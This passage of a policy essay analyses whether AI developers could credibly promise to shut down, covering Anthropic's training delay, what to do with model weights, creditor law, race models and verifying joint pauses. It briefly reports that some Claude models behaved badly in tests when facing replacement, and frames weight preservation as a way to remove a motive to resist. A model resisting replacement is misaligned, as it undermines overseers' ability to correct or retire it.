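No promise required the delay, and Anthropic announced it only after it had begun. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The delay is meant to be temporary.

It is hard to estimate how much the pause set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead. But Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic might also notice one.

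The staffing changes may turn out to be a bigger sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

Investors reacted well on the day. Nolan reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This does not show that delays cost nothing or are profitable, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were moving sharply anyway. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) noted that they had also risen 10.98% the Friday before, and that the Nasdaq index gained 1.45% on the day of the essay. Over the weekend, people in the industry had also been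 passing around unconfirmed rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The size of the rise also suggests that the delay wasn't its only cause. Based on the share counts in Anthropic's filing, the rise added more than $200 billion to the company's value, far more than six weeks of sales. If the delay had reduced that value by 2% and other news had increased it by 18%, the shares would still have risen by about 16%. A share price reflects only what investors expect to earn, so it can't show whether the delay made anyone safer.

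### Why a delay says little about closing

A developer that delays keeps its staff, weights and investors and expects to earn most of the money later, while closing would mean giving all of that up. Suppose a project is worth 1,000 and a six-week delay would cost 10. A developer that accepts the delay shows that it values the extra safety at 10 or more, but it might still refuse to give up the full 1,000 by closing.

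Developers also choose to delay when they can afford it. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, and OpenAI wasn't close to closing when it shelved its model. A promise to shut down is meant for a developer that is running out of money and might not survive even a six-week delay.

A company that never gave up anything for safety would be a poor candidate for a promise to close, and both companies have given something up. But their executives chose those sacrifices at the time, not to fulfill an earlier promise, so these cases don't show that executives would make a sacrifice their predecessors had chosen for them.

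### What to do with the weights

A developer that decides to close has to prevent its models from being used in the way its constraint forbids. It can delete the weights, store them, or give them to someone else.

Deleting a model is the most reliable option, provided the developer can find every copy. US regulators have already ordered such deletions on a small scale. In 2021, for example, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. But a large developer's models also run on other companies' computers. Anthropic can't shut down the copies of Claude that the Department of War has installed, so deleting its own copies would leave those working. A developer that has published its weights can't recall them.

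The law might also forbid a company from deleting a model. A company facing lawsuits or an official investigation generally has to keep relevant evidence, which could include a model that caused harm. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, so either would need legal advice before deleting anything.

Storing the weights preserves the evidence and lets the developer change its mind, but if the same executives can restart the model next year, the developer has only paused the project. It could encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, seven institutions, so that any four could unlock them together but no fewer could. Someone would still have to pay for secure storage for decades, and the weights would be a known target for thieves.

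Handing the weights over makes sense only if the recipient will respect the constraint. A government laboratory might be a good choice for a model that is too dangerous to sell, but it would be a terrible one if the developer had closed rather than help that government watch its citizens.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and a model that expects to be preserved may have less reason to resist. Anthropic also said that some users are attached to older models, that researchers can still learn from them, and that its models might have interests that matter morally.

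That commitment could lapse when a developer closes, because it is guaranteed only for the company's lifetime. But the reasons for it would still apply, and the first might be more pressing, since a developer about to close because its models are unsafe has a particular interest in not giving them a motive to resist.

Deleting a model's weights prevents anyone from stealing, buying or seizing them. The case for deletion is strongest for a developer's newest and most capable model, especially one it never released, and weak for an old model that rivals have overtaken, since a thief would gain little from it. A developer could reasonably preserve its older models and delete the one that led it to shut down. If it takes seriously the possibility that the new model has interests, split-key storage is a fair compromise, though it leaves some risk of theft.

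### Staff, hardware and customers

If a developer closed, its researchers could go to another company, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, where the law voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. The companies can protect specific trade secrets, but they can't stop researchers from using their general skills elsewhere.

A closing developer could instead keep paying its researchers to do safety work, during a long wind-down or at a new nonprofit. Paying a thousand researchers $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year. A developer could afford that if it closed with large reserves, but not if it waited until it couldn't meet payroll.

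Hardware raises a similar problem, because when a developer returns rented chips, the supplier can rent them to a less careful rival. The developer could prevent this for a while by paying to keep the chips idle, but that would be enormously expensive. A developer that owns its chips could sell them for scientific or medical work, but it would struggle to control what later owners did with them. All of this matters more if rivals are short of chips.

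Customers need time to leave. Lavabit shut down without warning its users, which protected their privacy, but they lost their mail. The Department of War gave itself up to six months to replace Claude, even while it called Anthropic a threat to national security. A hospital or a power company might need as long. If the constraint concerns a new model, the developer can keep its older ones running during that time. If the models already in use violate the constraint, running them for another month continues the violation, and the developer should probably cut off the dangerous uses first.

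A government could also refuse to let a developer close. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government called the company a risk and threatened to compel it to keep supplying its models. President Trump warned of civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help during the phase-out. It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to stay in business, but a developer whose models the military depends on should expect the government to try to keep it open.

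### Duties to investors and creditors

Directors of an ordinary company can't close a profitable business just because they want to. In 2010 a Delaware judge told the people who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, that they couldn't run a for-profit company while rejecting any aim of increasing its value to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's business, so their directors have more freedom. Delaware law protects how they balance purpose and profit, as long as they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a decision that no sensible person would approve. Closing to avoid a catastrophe could pass that test if the directors kept a careful record of their reasons.

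That freedom shrinks when a company runs out of money. A company that dissolves must pay or provide for its debts before shareholders get anything. Once it is insolvent, its creditors can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Directors who deleted a model worth billions of dollars while suppliers went unpaid would risk such a suit.

Bankruptcy would help a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments for computing power, because a bankrupt company can cancel contracts it can't afford and leave suppliers to claim a share of whatever is left. But the company then has to manage its property for its creditors' benefit, under a court's supervision, and the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. Outside bankruptcy, the developer has to settle its contracts but can decide what happens to the weights.

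The company behind Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, ran out of money while the service was still running. Investors had once valued the company at over $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. According to the company, a buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The service will keep running, and users' data will transfer to the buyer.

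The old owners lost their company, but the product survived instead of being decommissioned. Any limits they had placed on it will last only if the buyer chooses to keep them or is required to by law or the terms of sale. A developer that had promised to close rather than weaken its constraints could also lose control of its models to an owner who had made no such promise and kept them running.

Character.AI says the sale won't include the accounts and data of people under 18. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. US bankruptcy law gives some protection to promises about personal information but has no similar rule for promises about model weights. If a company's privacy policy promised not to transfer customers' personal information, the company generally can't sell it in bankruptcy unless the sale is consistent with the policy or a court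 approves it after a special review.

Congress added the privacy rule in 2005, after the failure of Toysmart, an online toy store. The store had promised never to share its customers' information, then tried to sell that information when it went out of business in 2000. The FTC sued. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of the store eventually paid $50,000 to have the customer list destroyed, so the creditors got some money and the store kept its promise. A foundation or government could buy a failed developer's weights to delete them, but it might have to outbid companies that wanted to use them.

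While it is still rich, a developer could also put its weights in a separate entity that licenses them to the business and has instructions to delete them or lock them away if the business fails. Banks already use such entities to keep assets out of a borrower's bankruptcy. Lenders would charge more, since they would lose their best security, and a court might still treat the two entities as one. The developer would also have to set this up well before the crisis, because courts can undo transfers that a company makes shortly before it fails.

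## What happens if one developer stops and its rivals do not

A developer could keep its promise to close, dispose of its weights safely and pay its creditors, and still leave the world in more danger. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for no longer promising to pause. The danger depends on what every developer does, and a company can promise only its own restraint. If a careful developer stopped alone, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research.

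Amodei adds that a careful developer makes its rivals safer. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Rivals can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. If Anthropic closed, the race would lose a careful competitor, and the remaining companies might become less careful. But Amodei admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

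### The risk with and without the careful developer

Suppose two developers are equally likely to be first to build an extremely powerful system, and only the first system matters. The careful developer's system would have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 6% chance, so the overall risk is 4%. If the careful developer leaves and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 6%. Its exit makes the world safer only if the rival's risk then falls by more than a third, to below 4%.

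More generally, let *p* be the careful developer's chance of being first, *c* its risk and *r* its rival's. If the rival's risk after the exit is *r′*, leaving lowers the overall risk when

r′ < pc + (1 − p)r.

If the careful developer had a 90% chance of being first, stopping would lower the overall risk only if the rival's risk fell below 2.4%. If it had a 10% chance, the rival's risk would only have to fall below 5.6%. A developer that is far behind can therefore stop without adding much risk.

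The 2% figure assumes that the developer keeps its constraints, but the promise applies only when it would otherwise weaken them. If weakening them would raise its risk to 5%, the overall risk if it carried on would be 5.5%, and the rival would have to improve only slightly for closing to be better. If the developer would become as dangerous as its rival, closing would not increase the overall risk even if the rival didn't change. The objection is much stronger if the developer would loosen its constraints only a little. If its risk would rise only to 3%, for example, the overall risk would be 4.5%, and the rival would have to cut its own risk by more than a quarter for closing to be better.

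The calculation also assumes that only the first system can cause a catastrophe. If either developer's system could cause one independently, the risk with both would be about 7.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.94), and the careful developer's exit would reduce it to 6% even if the rival changed nothing. Treating the risks as independent suits dangers such as criminals using a model to make weapons, since each additional model gives them another chance. The original assumption better fits a race for a system so powerful that nobody could compete with it afterward.

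### What race models predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus care. Each team has a level of *enmity*, *e*, toward the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

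Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. If the leader takes care *s* and is ahead by *L*, the second team can win only by cutting its own care below s − L. Winning that way is worth at most s − L to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These are equal when

s = L/e,

so the leader can take that much care, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake it.

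The paper doesn't consider teams leaving, but its formula can be applied to that case. Suppose e is 0.5 and three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so its level of care is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If it leaves, the second team has a lead of 0.4, and the risk falls to 20%. But if the capabilities are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the leader's exit cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, and the risk rises from 20% to 80%. In this model, the risk after an exit depends on how close the remaining teams are to each other.

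The paper's main results are that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In its model, teams choose once and can't respond to what others do, no government intervenes, and no team is more conscientious than the rest. Its results therefore don't show what happens when the most conscientious team leaves.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that decide how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. Each gains by reaching greater capability before the others but bears only part of the danger it adds. The figures are illustrative, and several come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the main case, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists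 in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way to that pace, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Supporters of unilateral restraint would like a much stronger result, but this one doesn't support the claim that restraint backfires. Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is divided. All the companies in his model put the same effort into safety, so it can't be used to test the fear that the safest company would be the one to slow down.

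*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and that those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A leader that slowed down might therefore lead its rivals to develop more safely, both by setting an example and by letting them catch up. But if it shut down, it could no longer set an example, and its former rivals would still be racing one another.

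*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives companies more ways to respond. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 4% if both keep pace with safety knowledge. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if the danger from racing is equivalent to a disaster rate of more than 6% a year.

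Each firm in the model cares only about itself. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable because each firm would rather hold back. At intermediate levels of danger, they may settle into either racing or restraint. This makes restraint look more achievable than *Racing to the Precipice* does, but both firms have to recognize the danger.

Their model also gives a reason to prefer pausing to closing. A firm may hold back partly because it knows that if it races, its rival will race too. A developer can still threaten to race in response after pausing, but not after deleting its weights and dismissing its staff.

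### Closing as a warning

The writer Michael Dickens argued in *A frontier AI company should shut down* (2026) that any one of the leading companies should close and announce that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. He doubts that someone else would simply build the same thing. He thinks governments would take the danger much more seriously if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars shut down because of it. Several companies say they would like to slow down but that others would rush ahead. If one of them stopped, the rest might start to believe they could coordinate.

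Dickens doesn't expect a closure to lead directly to good regulation, and he thinks the chance that any company will close is minimal. He argues that closing is still better than racing while doing some safety research. He thinks companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of AI taking over, so losing it would be acceptable. A developer could also stop building models and spend all its remaining money on safety research and coordination.

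Defenders of the companies reply that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. Dickens answers that they could study existing models or negotiate access to other companies' new ones. Amodei unintentionally supports Dickens's point by describing current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. But Dickens's alternative works only if the developer stops while it still has money.

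People who replied to Dickens raised other problems. One thought the public would say the company was making excuses because it couldn't win. Another imagined a rival's chief executive announcing the next day that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut down, and inviting people to invest in his own safe version. A third expected the US government to demand the weights, chips and research for national security, though someone replied that the odds were about even. Some suggested a company could stop training more powerful models but keep selling its existing ones.

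A company that kept a promise to shut down under economic pressure would be especially open to the suspicion that it was making excuses, because it really would be losing. If it had published its conditions years earlier, while it was doing well, and an outside judge confirmed that it had met them, people would have less reason to think it had invented a noble explanation for going out of business.

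Suppose the warning from closing either persuades governments to impose rules that cut the rival's risk from 6% to 1%, or has no effect. If the careful developer would otherwise have kept its risk at 2%, closing reduces the overall risk only if the chance of persuading governments is above 40%. If it would otherwise have weakened its constraints and raised its risk to 5%, the chance only has to be above 10%. Dickens's argument is much more plausible in the second case, which is the one a promise to shut down is meant for.

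### Rivals that see no danger

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would rather stop together than continue together. Karnofsky strongly disagrees, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a pause by another company.

A rival's gain when one developer stops doesn't by itself distinguish the two situations, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also gain when the other side stops. The important difference is whether the rival wants *everyone* to stop. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated would rather have everyone continue.

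| Outcome for a company | Its ranking in a prisoner's dilemma | Its ranking if it sees no danger |
|---|---|---|
| It continues and its rival stops | Best | Best |
| Both stop | Second | Third |
| Both continue | Third | Second |
| It stops and its rival continues | Worst | Worst |

Both companies in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome a binding agreement to stop, but a company with the rankings on the right would refuse one. It would value a rival's offer to stop only as a chance to get ahead. To make it stop, someone would have to change its mind about the danger or compel it by law.

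Karnofsky also argues that a company is most persuasive when it is winning, just as a chess player is more believable when offering a draw from the better position. If he is right, a careful developer that closed would lose some of its power to bring about a joint pause. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone could write them down in advance, which a promise to shut down would have to do.

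His view of rivals may now be too pessimistic, because he published it in February 2026, seven months before the heads of several leading companies called for slower development. But they might still welcome a rival's closure and do nothing in return.

### Doing what someone else would do anyway

The dispute over the replaceability argument is also a moral one. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work to support his family. A colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without scruples who will probably pursue the research more enthusiastically.

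If only the results matter, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this answer left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. On that view, George would have to treat his deepest convictions as just one more item in a calculation whose result depended on what another chemist would do.

Anthropic's founders are in some ways like George, since they worry about AI and build it partly because others would build it less carefully. They have a better case than George for doing the work, because they can publish safety methods and campaign for laws. But they have far more to gain personally, and their work can speed up the whole field, so they have more reason to distrust the conclusion that they should continue.

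Jonathan Glover examined a related excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, 100 armed bandits come upon 100 villagers who each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. If each bandit stole one villager's bowl, every bandit would clearly have harmed someone. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager notices the loss of a single bean, but all of them go hungry. Glover concluded that an act can be wrong even if its effect on each victim is too small to notice.

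Glover's example rebuts the argument that one developer's contribution to a dangerous race is tiny. It doesn't fully rebut the argument that a rival would replace that contribution, because the total harm would then stay the same. Glover was skeptical of people who refused in such cases merely to avoid being personally responsible for the harm. But in AI, rivals can rarely replace a developer's contribution completely. Few companies can build the most advanced models, and if one closed, the others would need time to hire its staff and find more computing power.

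The argument is also suspiciously easy to make, since even the most careless developer could use it as an excuse. If five companies each continue because the other four would, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, but together they produce a danger that none of them wanted.

How much it matters that rivals would continue depends on the constraint. If a developer refuses to build a mass surveillance system because taking part would be wrong, its constraint governs its own conduct, as Nozick's side constraints do, and a rival's plans don't affect it. A developer whose constraint exists only to reduce risk to the world has to consider what would happen after it shuts down. If closing raised that risk from 4% to 6%, it would defeat the constraint's purpose.

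Some safety constraints fall between these cases. A person could reasonably believe that nobody may impose a 2% chance of catastrophe on people who haven't agreed to it, even to prevent someone else from imposing a 6% chance. On that view, the developer should shut down, and its rival is to blame for the extra danger. But anyone who takes this position should admit that shutting down might lead to more deaths.

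### Promises to stop if others do

A developer could avoid much of the objection by promising to stop only if its rivals did too. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies came closer to this than ever before. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to "pace" the frontier, meaning to develop the most capable models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours.

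The four endorsed less than the headlines suggested, and none promised to stop if the others did. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Limits on speed would come later, through coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then with other governments. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

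Berkowitz also reported that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, Sacks said, people would know the companies were just seeking rules that favored them. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei made his proposal. A joint slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead, so outsiders should ask whether that company would accept the same terms if it were in second place. Anthropic's six-week delay that November partly met Sacks's challenge.

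On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for four kinds of safety checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start". Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by going faster.

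A promise that depended on other companies joining would have to specify how many must join. If it required all of them, a single holdout would release everyone. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five would do so is about 33%. The promise could instead take effect once companies with, say, 80% of the industry's computing power had signed. A trustee could hold the signed promises until then, so that no company had to go first.

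US competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses a plan in which developers hire the same auditor and each promises to pause some of its research if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Because one company's failure would reduce another's output, the plan might count as an agreement to restrict output. Pausing because a law required it would not break competition law, so the legally safest way to make a joint promise is to ask the government to impose it.

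Companies shouldn't use the law as a general excuse, though. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption or new legislation before addressing AI safety. He also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators.

A joint pause would relieve some of the economic pressure on a careful developer, since its customers couldn't leave for a newer model. But a company that had committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power would still owe that money, and might run out of money sooner than its rivals. An agreement could help by letting companies postpone those payments, though suppliers would have to agree.

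American companies also worry about China. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". By that reasoning, American projects could pause for perhaps months, depending on the lead, but could not all close permanently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes an agreement led by the United States and China, on the theory that together they could persuade nearly everyone else to stop or prevent them from continuing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that countries could agree to such a moratorium out of self-interest if they feared losing control of the technology.

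### Checking that rivals have stopped

A company can stop releasing models while it continues to train them, so rivals would need to see inside each other's projects, or trust someone who could, to confirm that the others had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for longer, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In their model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, which gives the rival less reason to try. *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, finds that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, because in its model a team that learns it has a close competitor can only respond by taking less care.

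Embedded evaluators would be a good start toward verifying a pause. ABC News reports that under Amodei's plan they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. To check a pause, they would need to know what every large cluster of chips the company owned or rented was doing, and to test models that the company used only internally. They would also have to watch for research that makes training more efficient, since a company could do much of it during a pause and then advance quickly when the pause ended. They would have to be free to tell rivals what they found, because a competitor might not stop based on a report as heavily redacted as METR's on Anthropic's progress.

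Evaluators inside companies can't find a secret project elsewhere. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem for a proposed pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. Both countries would keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to overtake the other side. Gan assumes that computing power would double every six months, growing about a thousandfold in five years. In his model that would make research about 32 times as fast, so an advance that took 32 months at the start of the pause would take about one month at the end. Inspectors would have to detect cheating much faster by then, unless the agreement also limited the growth of computing power.

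A joint promise to close for good would be easier to check in some ways, because customers, staff and suppliers would notice if a company reopened. But no inspector could be sure that a company had deleted every copy of its weights, and the first company to close could not restart if the others cheated. The companies could reduce that risk by closing in stages. Each might give up a fifth of its chips at a time and delete its newest model only after inspectors confirmed that the others had reached the same point.
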